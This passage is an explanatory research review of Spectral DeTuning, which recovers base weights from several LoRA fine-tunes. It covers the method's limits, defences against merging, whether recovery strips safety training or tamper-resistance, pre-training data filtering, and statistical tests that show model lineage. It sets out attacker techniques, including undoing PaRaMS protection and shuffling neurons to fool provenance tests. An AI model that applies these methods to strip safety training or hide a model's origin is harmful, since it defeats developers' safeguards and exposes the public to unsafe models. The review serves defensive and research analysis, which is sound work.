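
Estimating the ranks from the fine-tunes then leads the method to the wrong answer. Suppose every adapter has rank 16, with a shared piece S of rank 4 and an independent piece of rank 12. Subtracting one model from another cancels the shared piece, so each difference has rank 24, and the estimated rank of each adapter is half that, 12. W doesn't fit within that limit, because the true changes from it have rank 16. Only W + S fits with zero loss, so the user can't detect the error from the loss.

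The same thing happens when the models share an entire training stage. Given twelve LoRA versions of one chat model, Spectral DeTuning would recover their last common ancestor, which is the chat model, and not the pre-trained weights from which the chat model was trained.

An attacker who wants the pre-trained weights therefore needs fine-tunes that branched off before any shared fine-tuning. The 15 Mistral models in the benchmark meet this condition because each was trained separately on example answers. A company would more naturally do the expensive general training once and branch afterwards. When Horwitz and colleagues published their method, they knew of no foundation model that had several released versions and used LoRA for alignment, so they were warning about a practice that might develop.

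### Are real adapters independent enough?

Adapters may overlap much more than the benchmark suggests. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed 500 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, each trained on a different instruction-following task. They stacked the corresponding matrices from all the adapters and split the result into directions ordered by size. In every layer, most of the information lay in 16 or fewer directions.

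Kaushik and colleagues then rebuilt individual adapters from these main directions alone. The rebuilt adapters performed well, even on tasks not used to find the directions, while adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did far worse. They use this result to compress large collections of adapters, not to study recovery, so what follows about recovery is an inference.

If the overlap were complete, recovery would be impossible. Suppose the columns of every adapter are linear combinations of the same r vectors. If we add to W any matrix whose columns are also combinations of those vectors, each fine-tune will still differ from the new W by a matrix of rank r or less. The fine-tunes therefore don't determine the base at all in those directions, even if the rows of the adapters have nothing in common. The average of the fine-tunes would already fit perfectly, so without the rank scheduler,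 Spectral DeTuning would stop there in the first round with a loss of zero.

Real adapters are not confined so strictly to common directions. Kaushik and colleagues note that many more directions exist beyond the top 100 they plot, and recovery worked on the adapters in LoWRA Bench. But if most of each change lies in common directions, recovery has to determine the base from the small remainder. It might then need more models or rounds, and it would be more sensitive to noise. Running Spectral DeTuning on random subsets of the 500 Mistral adapters would show whether this happens.

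### Rounding to 16 bits

Storage is the most likely source of noise, because developers usually save merged language models in a 16-bit format, which rounds every weight. *LoWRA Bench* avoids this rounding by storing the adapters separately from the base and merging them in 32-bit precision. Even the Stable Diffusion test used adapter files that the researchers merged themselves.

The rounding is large enough to matter. The format bfloat16, which Horwitz and colleagues used to train the Mistral adapters, keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 6 × 10⁻⁵ apart, so rounding can move a weight by up to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Near 0.001 it can move a weight by up to 4 × 10⁻⁶. The typical change to a weight in the benchmark was about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for training on example answers and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for DPO. Rounding errors can thus be as large as the DPO change itself. (The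 other common 16-bit format, float16, has steps eight times finer.)

Rounding would not necessarily hide the adapters, though. If the errors are random, they spread over all 4,096 directions of a large matrix, whereas an adapter concentrates its change in 64. If the weights are near 0.001 and a change the size of the DPO change spreads evenly over 64 directions, each of its singular values is about 0.006, while those of the rounding errors stay below roughly 0.0003. The search should still find the adapter's main directions, but it would lose the weakest ones, and the recovered weights would be much less exact than in the benchmark.

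Rounding could help an attacker in some cases. If the developer also stored the base in bfloat16, every base weight is a value that format can represent. Changing a weight near 0.01 by 1 × 10⁻⁵ moves it less than half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values, so the merged weight rounds back to its base value. If most of the fine-tunes have exactly the same value for a weight, that value is probably the base's. For the other weights, the attacker could run the usual recovery and round each estimate to the nearest bfloat16 value. The benchmark's files are 32-bit, so it doesn't test whether this would allow near-exact recovery from 16-bit releases.

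### Full fine-tuning

Spectral DeTuning does not work on full fine-tunes, because their changes to the base weights can have full rank. Horwitz and colleagues call this the most general case and probably the hardest, and leave it to future work.

Averaging fine-tunes is a poor substitute. It takes 100 of them to reduce the typical error tenfold, even if their changes to the base weights are unrelated. Averaging never removes any part the changes have in common, and changes from training on example answers seem to have one. If that part made up 17% of the changes' squared size, the typical error would stay above 41% of a single model's, no matter how many models one averaged.

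A full fine-tune can still reveal base weights if it leaves them unchanged. In the OLMo-2-1B training stage that Shiromani measured, rounding left 48% of the weights unchanged. If eight siblings each kept a random 48% of their base's weights, about 95% of the base values would survive in at least two of them, and an attacker could look for values that several models share. The true share would probably be lower, because rounding tends to erase changes to larger weights, so the siblings would mostly keep the same ones. This approach would fail after long or intensive training, which changes nearly every weight.

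### Defences

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against their attack, and noted that a developer can't take back models already public. They suggested that developers might modify training so that recovery needs an infeasible number of fine-tunes. Given the limits above, simpler precautions might also help, such as deriving every release from one safety-trained model, or using full fine-tuning for at least the stage the developer wants to protect.

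Researchers have also developed defences against a related practice, unauthorized merging, in which someone combines the weights of several fine-tunes without permission to get all their abilities. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) proposes MergeGuard, which first retrains the model to spread what it has learned over many weights, then subtracts a small part of the fine-tuning change from selected weights. The protected model loses less than 1.5% of its performance, but merging it with another model produces one that performs poorly. On a traffic-sign dataset, for example, accuracy after merging fell from 86.78% to 12.19%.

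*Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes MergeBarrier, which rewrites a model's weights without retraining. It multiplies the query and key matrices in each attention layer by a matrix that flips a chosen number of directions. The flips cancel when the model multiplies queries by keys, so its attention works as before. MergeBarrier also replaces the feed-forward weights with the coefficients of a polynomial that gives nearly the same output.

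Both defences are aimed at an attacker who already has the base model and wants the abilities that fine-tuning added, whereas an attacker who uses Spectral DeTuning has the fine-tunes and wants the base. The defences' success against merging is therefore weak evidence that they would prevent recovery of the base weights. Chen and colleagues also explicitly exclude LoRA fine-tunes from the threats they consider.

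MergeBarrier's flips might hinder recovery if the developer chose different ones for each release. The differences between releases would then have a higher rank, and with enough flips there would be no low-rank change left to find. If every release had the same flips, they would become part of the shared weights, and Spectral DeTuning would return query and key matrices that differ from the base's but produce the same attention.

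An older defence called PaRaMS shuffles neurons and rescales attention weights. According to Li and colleagues, an attacker can undo the shuffling by matching neurons between models and undo the scaling by dividing by the base model's weights. Someone trying to recover the base doesn't have those weights, but fine-tunes of the same base are usually so similar that dividing one's weights by another's should reveal how their scales differ. An attacker could then probably bring all the fine-tunes to a common scale before starting the recovery.

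## Does recovering base weights restore capabilities or undo safety training?

Recovering the exact base weights restores everything the base model could do, including anything later training suppressed. The danger depends on how the developer released the model and what people could already do with the released files. Horwitz and colleagues describe a developer who pre-trains a model on a large, unsafe dataset, trains it to behave safely, and publishes only the finished version, assuming that nobody can recover the original. They warn that recovering the original version of a future superhuman model could have catastrophic consequences.

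### The premises of the safety argument

Base-weight recovery defeats a developer's safety training only if four things are true:

1. The developer has not released the base model.
2. Several merged LoRA fine-tunes of that base are public.
3. The safety training lies in the adapters, so removing them removes it.
4. The base has capabilities worth withholding.

An attacker could then compute the base model from the downloaded files, within the method's technical limits, and would have a dangerous model with no safety training. If any of the four conditions is false, the attack fails or its result is harmless or already public.

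Many developers publish their base models, so there is no need to recover them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured in *TamperBench* how well safety training survives deliberate changes to a model. They could test the base models of Qwen3 and Llama 3, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters, alongside the versions that the developers had trained further, because those base models are available to download.

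OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight language models that had already gone through post-training. OpenAI withheld their base weights, but it released only one model of each size and trained the two sizes in separate runs, so neither base had the group of fine-tunes that Spectral DeTuning needs.

Outsiders can only fine-tune models they can download, so their fine-tunes can't be used to recover a base that was never released. Horwitz and colleagues point to Hugging Face and civitai as plentiful sources of LoRA models, but recovery from outsiders' fine-tunes of gpt-oss-20b, for example, would return only gpt-oss-20b itself. A withheld base can have several public fine-tunes only if the developer or a partner with private access made them, or if the developer once published the base and withdrew it after others had fine-tuned it.

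Safety training could plausibly lie in adapters. One well-known method, circuit breaking, trains low-rank adapters that scramble the model's internal processing of harmful material and leave other text alone. But outsiders often can't tell how a developer did its safety training. Hossain and colleagues describe the details as unknown for Qwen and Mistral. OpenAI reports that it trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, and rounded over 90% of the weights to about four bits each. Even if that training had made a low-rank change, the rounding would probably have obscured it.

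In 2024, releasing families of related models, such as LLaMA 2 and Code LLaMA, and using LoRA in leading models were both growing trends, but Horwitz and colleagues knew of no release that combined them. Qwen3, Llama 3 and gpt-oss offer no clear example either, although three families are too few to show that none exists.

A research release by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), *Deep Ignorance*, comes closer. It includes a suite of 6.9-billion-parameter models that they pre-trained themselves, some with circuit-breaking adapters. They also published the models without adapters, so an attacker would gain nothing by recovering those versions.

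OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, for biological and chemical harm and for cyberattacks, to test whether it had capabilities worth withholding. The model did not reach the level that OpenAI's risk framework calls "High" in either area. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching it without such training. This was the developer's own test of a 2025 model, and the result will not hold indefinitely. Hossain and colleagues note that leading open models lag only several months behind closed ones, whose developers have warned that these closed models may be reaching dangerous capability levels.

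None of these releases meets all four conditions, so the argument is a warning about a way developers could release models. It does not yet describe a known breach.

### What retraining can already do

Even if all four premises held, recovery might add little, because anyone who has a model's weights can train them further. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, most of which involved further training. They used StrongREJECT to score, from 0 to 1, how fully and convincingly each model answered harmful requests. For each model and attack, they searched for the most harmful settings that reduced the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%.

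Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller set of early tests, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct were about as vulnerable as their 8-billion-parameter relatives. Special defences helped little. The best result among the published defended models came from the TAR method, which lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on the general test had already dropped from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

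The same experiments suggest how much an attacker would gain by starting from the base. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 0.84 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the post-trained Qwen3-4B, and the other Qwen3 sizes showed a similar pattern. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-following versions usually scored higher than their bases after the attacks, apparently because they wrote better answers, so an attacker who already had the released Llama model would have had no reason to want its base.

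A base model is also not a ready-made harmful assistant. Mistral-7B's base model had no training to refuse, but it often failed to give a useful answer. Before any tampering, it scored 0.31, compared with 0.64 for the instruction-following version. Hossain and colleagues think it scored lower mainly because it was poor at following instructions.

Further training also weakens unlearning, which changes a trained model to suppress particular knowledge. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proposes K-FADE, a method that makes unwanted text less likely while limiting changes to the model's other outputs. In the paper's tests, K-FADE did this better than earlier methods, including on proxy questions for weapons-related knowledge, but fine-tuning still weakened the effect.

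McKinney and colleagues found that reapplying the original K-FADE update often restored the suppression. A company that offers fine-tuning as an online service could do this after every customer's training run. This safeguard doesn't help with open weights, because nobody can make the people who download a model reapply the update.

### What exact recovery would add

The strength of this objection depends on how easy retraining is, and researchers are trying to make it harder. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents *PATCHER*, a defence that alternates between two stages. It first simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful examples. It then trains the model to keep giving safe answers when the weight change from that attack is added to its own weights.

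In the main tests on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, attackers who fully fine-tuned the model got harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 56.0% after ordinary safety training. The benefit depended heavily on the attacker's data, and with a different training set the corresponding figures were 71.4% and 76.1%.

Other work tries to make every kind of fine-tuning resource-intensive. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) replaces each feed-forward block with a deep stack of thin layers that gives nearly the same output. Running a model requires keeping only the latest layer's results, but training it requires keeping every layer's, so the extra depth greatly increases the memory needed for training. Sakamoto and colleagues tested several ways around the lock and found none that made fine-tuning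 efficient again. They accept that no lock can stop someone who has the resources to pre-train an equivalent model or to train one on the locked model's outputs.

Base-weight recovery adds little for attackers today, partly because most safety training is so easy to undo. It would become more valuable if defences like these succeed. Suppose a developer makes several LoRA fine-tunes of an unreleased base and builds a highly durable defence into each adapter. Retraining any of the released models might be very hard, but Spectral DeTuning would remove the adapters and recover the undefended base. The defence's resistance to training wouldn't matter, because recovery doesn't train the model.

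(A feed-forward lock of the kind that Sakamoto and colleagues propose would obstruct recovery too, since the released file no longer contains the original feed-forward matrices. Their method leaves the attention matrices as they were.)

Recovery also needs less than retraining. An attacker who retrains a model needs suitable data and has to check that the model still works afterwards. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on lost capability and searched only for the most harmful score, the full fine-tuning attack cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the general test from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with harmful requests but be too damaged to help much with them. Spectral DeTuning uses no data and never runs the model, and a successful recovery doesn't cause this damage.

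The attacker also doesn't have to know what the developer removed. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased base has memorised private facts about some people. It fine-tunes several models from that base, using a separate low-rank update in each to suppress the facts, then publishes the merged models. An attacker who retrains one of these models may revive some of the facts, but has no obvious way to tell whether any are still missing. The recovered base would contain all of them, along with everything else that the fine-tuning changed. Subtracting the base from each released model would also isolate that model's adapter, which might reveal something about private training data.

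These advantages apply only to recovery of the actual weights. Training a released model to behave like a base is much easier, but its weights can still differ from the real base's, and so can its answers on anything the new training didn't cover. The researcher Jack Morris retrained gpt-oss-20b in this way, and VentureBeat (2025) described the result as a base model "extracted" from it. Morris told critics that he had recovered the base's distribution of outputs "with some error" and did not claim to have its weights.

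### Why filtering the pre-training data is different

Refusal training, unlearning and circuit breaking change a model that has already learned the dangerous material. If the developer instead removes that material from the pre-training data, the base model never learns it, so recovering the base weights can't restore it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some models on all the data and others on versions without documents relevant to biological threats. The strict filter discarded every document flagged by a keyword list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the final training phase and keep the harmless ones. This kind of filtering used less than 1% of the training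 computation.

The researchers measured biological knowledge with harmless questions related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the standard multiple-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second test in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, while their general knowledge was about the same as the unfiltered model's.

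The filtered models still resisted retraining substantially after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo other existing safeguards within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not change what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

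However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend using both, but no combination they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. If a developer added circuit-breaking adapters to several fine-tunes of a filtered base, base-weight recovery would remove the circuit breaking and leave only the filtering, so the recovered model could use dangerous information from its prompt.

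These results come from one subject area and fairly small models, and the tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need. OpenAI also filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the gpt-oss pre-training data, and gpt-oss-120b stayed below "High" under adversarial fine-tuning. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' findings, but without an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison, it doesn't show that filtering was the reason.

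### Using the base to repair a fine-tune

Access to base weights can also help people repair a model. Fine-tuning on one task often damages unrelated abilities. In an extreme example from *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026), training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 1.1%. The paper proposes a repair method, DG-Hard, that needs only the weights before and after fine-tuning.

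For each matrix, DG-Hard subtracts the base from the fine-tune and takes the singular value decomposition of the difference. Abro and Tahir assume that the few large pieces carry what the model learned for the task, and that the many small ones are mostly random noise from training. To separate the two, they use a threshold from statistics that depends on the median singular value. For a square matrix, it is about 2.86 times the median. DG-Hard discards every piece below the threshold and adds the rest back to the base:

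repaired weights = base + large pieces of (fine-tune − base)

Abro and Tahir fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on seven tasks each, then tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least three percentage points and raised 55 by at least that much. A good repair should reverse the losses and keep the gains, so they measured both. They compared DG-Hard with several alternatives. The closest was WiSE-FT, a weighted average of the base and fine-tuned models.

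| | DG-Hard | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of each loss recovered | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Average share of each gain kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy kept on the fine-tuning task | 97.3% | 97.5% |

In the mathematics example, DG-Hard recovered 87.6% of the loss, corresponding to a score of about 82%. WiSE-FT did slightly better there, at 92.3%. DG-Hard's advantage came mostly from the Qwen model. On Llama, WiSE-FT had the better overall balance in four of the seven cases and tied in two.

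The repair also restored some safety behaviour, although it used no safety data. Training Llama on a common-sense reasoning task lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 88.0% to 75.5%, and DG-Hard raised it to 84.0%. For the Qwen model after medical training, however, the repair lowered the refusal rate from 99.5% to 91.5%, below the original model's 95.0%.

The repair could restore safety in these experiments because the "base" was a released model that already had safety training. With a raw pre-trained base, it would have no refusals to restore and might remove some that fine-tuning had added. Abro and Tahir had the original weights, so they did not test the method on a recovered base.

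DG-Hard would do almost nothing to the LoRA fine-tunes that Spectral DeTuning uses as input. Because an adapter's rank is so low, most singular values of the difference are zero apart from rounding. The median and the threshold are then close to zero too, so DG-Hard would keep nearly the whole adapter. The two methods would be more useful together for someone who had lost access to a base but still had several LoRA fine-tunes of it and one damaged full fine-tune. That person could recover the base from the LoRA models and use it to repair the full fine-tune.

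## How can a test show that two models were not trained independently?

Checking for a low-rank difference can link two LoRA fine-tunes to the same base, but the check is inconclusive if one of the models is a full fine-tune. A more general test is whether two sets of weights resemble each other in a way that separate training runs would almost never produce.

### Why the order of neurons matters

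A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. Before pre-training, all these weights are random and no position is tied to a particular role. The position of a neuron that learns to respond to dates, for example, depends on the random start. A run from a different start may well produce a similar neuron, but probably in another position. Fine-tuning usually changes each trained neuron only a little, so the thousandth neuron of a fine-tune still resembles the thousandth neuron of its parent.

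The order has no effect on what the network computes. Take a network with one input, x, and two neurons, then swap the neurons:

```
            neuron 1      neuron 2      output
original    max(0, 3x)    max(0, -x)    2 × neuron 1 + 4 × neuron 2
swapped     max(0, -x)    max(0, 3x)    4 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2
```

Both versions give the same output for every input, such as 6 when x is 1 and 8 when x is -2. But the weights have changed from (3, -1, 2, 4) to (-1, 3, 4, 2), and the cosine similarity between the two lists is only 0.33.

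Changes like this are called function-preserving transformations. Wang's shuffle of one Qwen2.5 block was an example, and *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports a similar drop of 0.93 to 0.99 in the cosines between public fine-tunes of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 and their bases. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports tests in which methods designed to ignore the order still worked after such shuffles.

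Reordering neurons is only one way to disguise a model. One can also:

- reorder the positions in the list of numbers that passes from block to block
- rotate that list, which mixes its positions
- rotate the query and key matrices together, so that their product stays the same
- replace the weights that rescale each block's input
- multiply one feed-forward matrix by a constant and divide a later one by it

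In each case, compensating changes elsewhere in the model keep its output the same.

### The null hypothesis

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tests of the null hypothesis that two models' weights are statistically independent. Both use the correspondence between the models' neurons. The first relies on the order of the neurons, and the second still works after someone has shuffled them.

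Only the initial weights are treated as random. The data, its order and every other choice count as part of the training procedure. Two models with independent random initial weights therefore satisfy the null hypothesis of independence even if their developers used the same training data, or trained one model to imitate the other's outputs. A base model and its fine-tune don't satisfy it, and neither do two fine-tunes of the same base.

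The p-value is the probability of finding a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the two models were trained independently. A very small p-value is a reason to reject independence.

### Simulating other training runs

The most direct way to find out how similar unrelated models can be would be to train one of them again from many random starts. That would be far too expensive for a large language model. Zhu and colleagues' permutation test gets the same kind of comparison by shuffling the finished model. It requires the two models to have the same architecture, and it makes two assumptions about one of them, here called model 1:

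1. Before training, every order of its neurons was equally likely. Standard random initialisation has this property because it draws every neuron's weights from the same distribution.
2. Training treated the neurons alike, whatever their position. Shuffling the neurons and then training must give the same result as training and then shuffling. Common training algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam satisfy this condition.

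The same training procedure could then just as easily have produced a shuffled copy of model 1 from another random start. If the models are independent, the original order is no more likely than any shuffled order to resemble the order in model 2. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.

The test measures the similarity between models 1 and 2, then shuffles model 1 at random and measures the similarity again. Each shuffle moves all the affected weights together, so the copy computes the same function as the original. After repeating this many times, the p-value is:

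p = (1 + number of copies more similar than the original) / (1 + number of copies)

Suppose there are 99 copies and the original is more similar to model 2 than any of them. The p-value is then 1/100, or 0.01. If four of the copies were more similar than the original, it would be 5/100. Under the null hypothesis, the original is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it comes first exactly 1% of the time. (The test breaks ties at random.)

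This is true whatever the training data. Two models trained on identical text may learn many similar neurons, but every shuffled copy of model 1 contains those neurons too. Shared data can therefore make model 1 more similar to model 2, but it raises the similarity of the shuffled copies just as much.

The guarantee needs no assumptions about how model 2 was made, so a developer who knows how its own model was trained can use that model as model 1 and test a suspicious model without trusting the supplier's account. The assumptions about model 1 must still be true. They would fail if the developer gave neurons different learning rates according to their position, or sorted them by size after training. Zhu and colleagues provide a slightly more general version of the proof to cover dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

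Zhu and colleagues point out that exact p-values let the user choose the false-positive rate directly. This matters when there are many comparisons, because a threshold of 0.01 would produce about 100 false positives in 10,000 unrelated pairs. With 99 copies, the p-value can't go below 0.01, and reaching one in a million would take 999,999.

### Faster tests using matched neurons

The guarantee is the same for any measure of similarity, but some measures are better at detecting related models. Zhu and colleagues first used the distance between the two models' weights, with 99 copies. They then designed two measures whose p-values can be calculated with a formula, without any copies.

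One of these uses the up-projection matrix, which holds some of the incoming weights in each feed-forward block and has one row per neuron. The method calculates the cosine similarity between every row in model 1 and every row in model 2, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For a base and its fine-tune, this should mostly pair each neuron with the one in the same position. For independent models, every pairing is equally likely.

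Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. With four neurons, for example:

| Neurons in model 2 paired with 1, 2, 3, 4 | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0.6 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | -1.0 |

Four neurons are too few for a useful test, because independent models would produce the first pairing one time in 24. With thousands of neurons, even a modest correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance. The standard formula for converting the correlation to a p-value is a close approximation for that many neurons.

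The other measure pairs neurons by their activations, the values they produce when the models run. Zhu and colleagues used random token sequences as input. The up-projection version needs only the weights.

Each block's neurons can be shuffled separately, so the blocks' p-values are independent under the null hypothesis. Fisher's method combines them into one. If 32 blocks each gave a p-value of 0.1, which is weak evidence on its own, the combined p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

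### Results on 21 models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with the architecture of Llama 7B and publicly documented origins. These models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 are independent. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. The distance measure gave each of them a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 copies. The two faster tests gave them p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the limit of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. The p-values for the independent pairs were spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, as they should be.

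Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-token predictions than two independently trained models did.

The tests still detected the relationship after long further training. Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama, was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, which is 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The faster tests gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The up-projection test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2 70B. Comparing Llama 2 70B with Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture, gave a p-value of 0.57.

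As a further check on false positives, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset, with different random starting weights and data orders. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The permutation test and its two faster versions gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.93, so none rejected independence at the usual 0.05 threshold. These runs were short by current standards, but the theory behind the tests also covers longer ones.

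### Matching activations in a disguised model

Anyone who shuffles a fine-tune's neurons before releasing it can defeat these tests. Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2 7B and two of its fine-tunes with function-preserving transformations, then compared them with the original Llama 2. The faster tests gave p-values between 0.24 and 0.86, which look like results for independent models.

The activation-matching test uses a relationship that the shuffle can't break. In the feed-forward blocks of Llama and many other models, each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, one in a gate matrix and one in the up-projection matrix. The neuron calculates a value from each, passes the gate value through a simple function, and multiplies the two. Shuffling the neurons without changing the output therefore requires moving both sets of weights together.

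The test works as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and record every neuron's gate and up-projection values.
2. Pair the models' neurons using only the gate values.
3. Pair them again using only the up-projection values.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two pairings.

If someone shuffles four neurons into the order 3, 1, 4, 2, pairing neurons by their gate values and pairing them by their up-projection values should both recover this order. The correlation between the two pairings is then 1, even though neither follows the original order. For unrelated models, the two pairings should usually differ.

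This test compares activations, so it needs inputs. Zhu and colleagues used text from WikiText-103, a public collection of Wikipedia articles, so the examiner doesn't need either model's training data. When the models have different widths, the test fills the missing rows with zeros.

The test gave values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for all the related pairs among the 21 models and for the disguised versions of Llama 2. It also withstood an attack that takes more compute, which the researchers tried on Vicuna 7B v1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2. They replaced one feed-forward block with a randomly initialised block twice as wide, then trained the new block to reproduce the old one's outputs. They did this separately for each of the 32 blocks. Each new block still matched the corresponding block in Llama 2, with values below 10⁻²⁶. They didn't test retraining all the blocks together.

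Some models, including GPT-2, have no gate matrix. To test these, the researchers trained a gated block to imitate the original block in each model, then compared the imitations. The test gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its independently trained predecessor.

### Why the activation-matching test has no exact guarantee

The permutation test's guarantee depends on the random order of the neurons. The activation-matching test ignores that order by design, so the same proof doesn't apply. If two independent models happened to learn neurons with similar gate and up-projection values, both pairings could match those neurons correctly, and the correlation would then be high without any shared ancestry.

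The retraining experiment suggests that this concern applies in practice. The new blocks started from their own random weights and learned only by imitating the old blocks' outputs, yet the test matched them. Imitation alone doesn't make two models dependent under the original null hypothesis, so a low value from this test can evidently reflect either inherited weights or a shared function. Ordinary distillation may not have the same effect, because training a model on another model's final outputs constrains it much less than training it to reproduce a particular block.

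On the 141 independent pairs, the test's values were close to uniformly distributed, as valid p-values would be, but many of those pairs compare fine-tunes from the same two families, so they aren't separate checks. For the two OLMo models trained on the same data, the values were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 as training progressed. Four values are too few to establish a trend, and one value of 0.03 could easily be chance. Training both models for much longer would show whether the test eventually gives false positives on similar models.

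Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a test can be this robust and still have exact p-values. Until someone finds one, an examiner must choose between a proven false-positive rate and protection against simple disguises. Running both tests helps, because a low p-value from the permutation test keeps its guarantee, while a high one may only mean that someone shuffled the neurons.

### Finding inherited parts

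A developer can also reuse only part of a model. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, combines some layers from Mistral 7B with layers of a different design. Zhu and colleagues applied their matching method to the embedding matrix, which converts tokens to lists of numbers, and to individual matrices in the first block. The p-value was 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the embeddings and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the attention query matrix, but it was 0.72 for the up-projection matrix, so the usual up-projection test would have missed the connection in that block.

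The activation-matching test can compare every block in one model with every block in another. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, or removing parts of it and training what was left. The test matched each of the smaller model's 28 blocks to one of the larger model's 32. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, so Meta seems to have removed every sixth block starting with block 11. Two blocks counted as a match when the test gave a value below 0.0001. If the values behave like p-values, the 896 comparisons would produce about 0.09 false matches on average.

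The same method located 13 of the 16 blocks of Llama 3.2 1B. It also showed that Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, an Nvidia model with 16 blocks, had kept the first 15 blocks and the last block of Llama 3.1 8B. In the first block of Llama 3.2 3B, the pairing suggested that the 8,192 remaining neurons came from throughout the original 14,336, rather than being the first 8,192.

### Other tests that produce p-values

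Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, come closest to an independent check of the underlying idea. They trained four small models, using two random seeds and two datasets. The embeddings clearly matched when models shared a seed and had no significant match when they didn't, so the resemblance came from shared starting weights rather than shared data.

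Their method, MDIR, usually begins with the embeddings and doesn't run the models. It finds the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's, then looks for the reordering closest to that rotation. The score c measures how closely they agree. For embeddings of width n, c is n when the agreement is perfect and usually far smaller when the rotation is random. The null hypothesis is that every rotation is equally likely, which gives approximately:

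p ≤ n! × exp(-c²/2)

The factor n! (n × (n - 1) × … × 1) accounts for the search through every possible order. With a width of 896, c must exceed about 102 for the formula to give a value below 1.

Zhang and Goldstein replaced the tokenizer of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained new embeddings from scratch, while keeping the other weights and continuing to train them. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and the test found no evidence of dependence. By 12 billion tokens, c had reached 325.9, for a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶, because the new embeddings had come to match the order of the inherited weights around them.

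Such an extreme p-value is only as reliable as its null hypothesis. Zhang and Goldstein assume that unrelated models differ by a uniformly random rotation. This is less secure than the assumption behind the permutation test, because Adam treats all orderings of the neurons alike but not all rotations, which they acknowledge makes Adam harder to analyse.

When the weights aren't available, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model derives from a particular training run by querying the model. The examiner needs a record of that run's training data. The test gave p-values of 10⁻⁵ or lower for all but three of 40 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo models, and those three had also become much worse at predicting the original kind of text. P-values from other methods may be for a different hypothesis. For instance, *Provable Model Provenance Set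 for Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether several candidate models are equally close to a target model. Many weight fingerprints give no p-value, only a similarity score to compare with a threshold.

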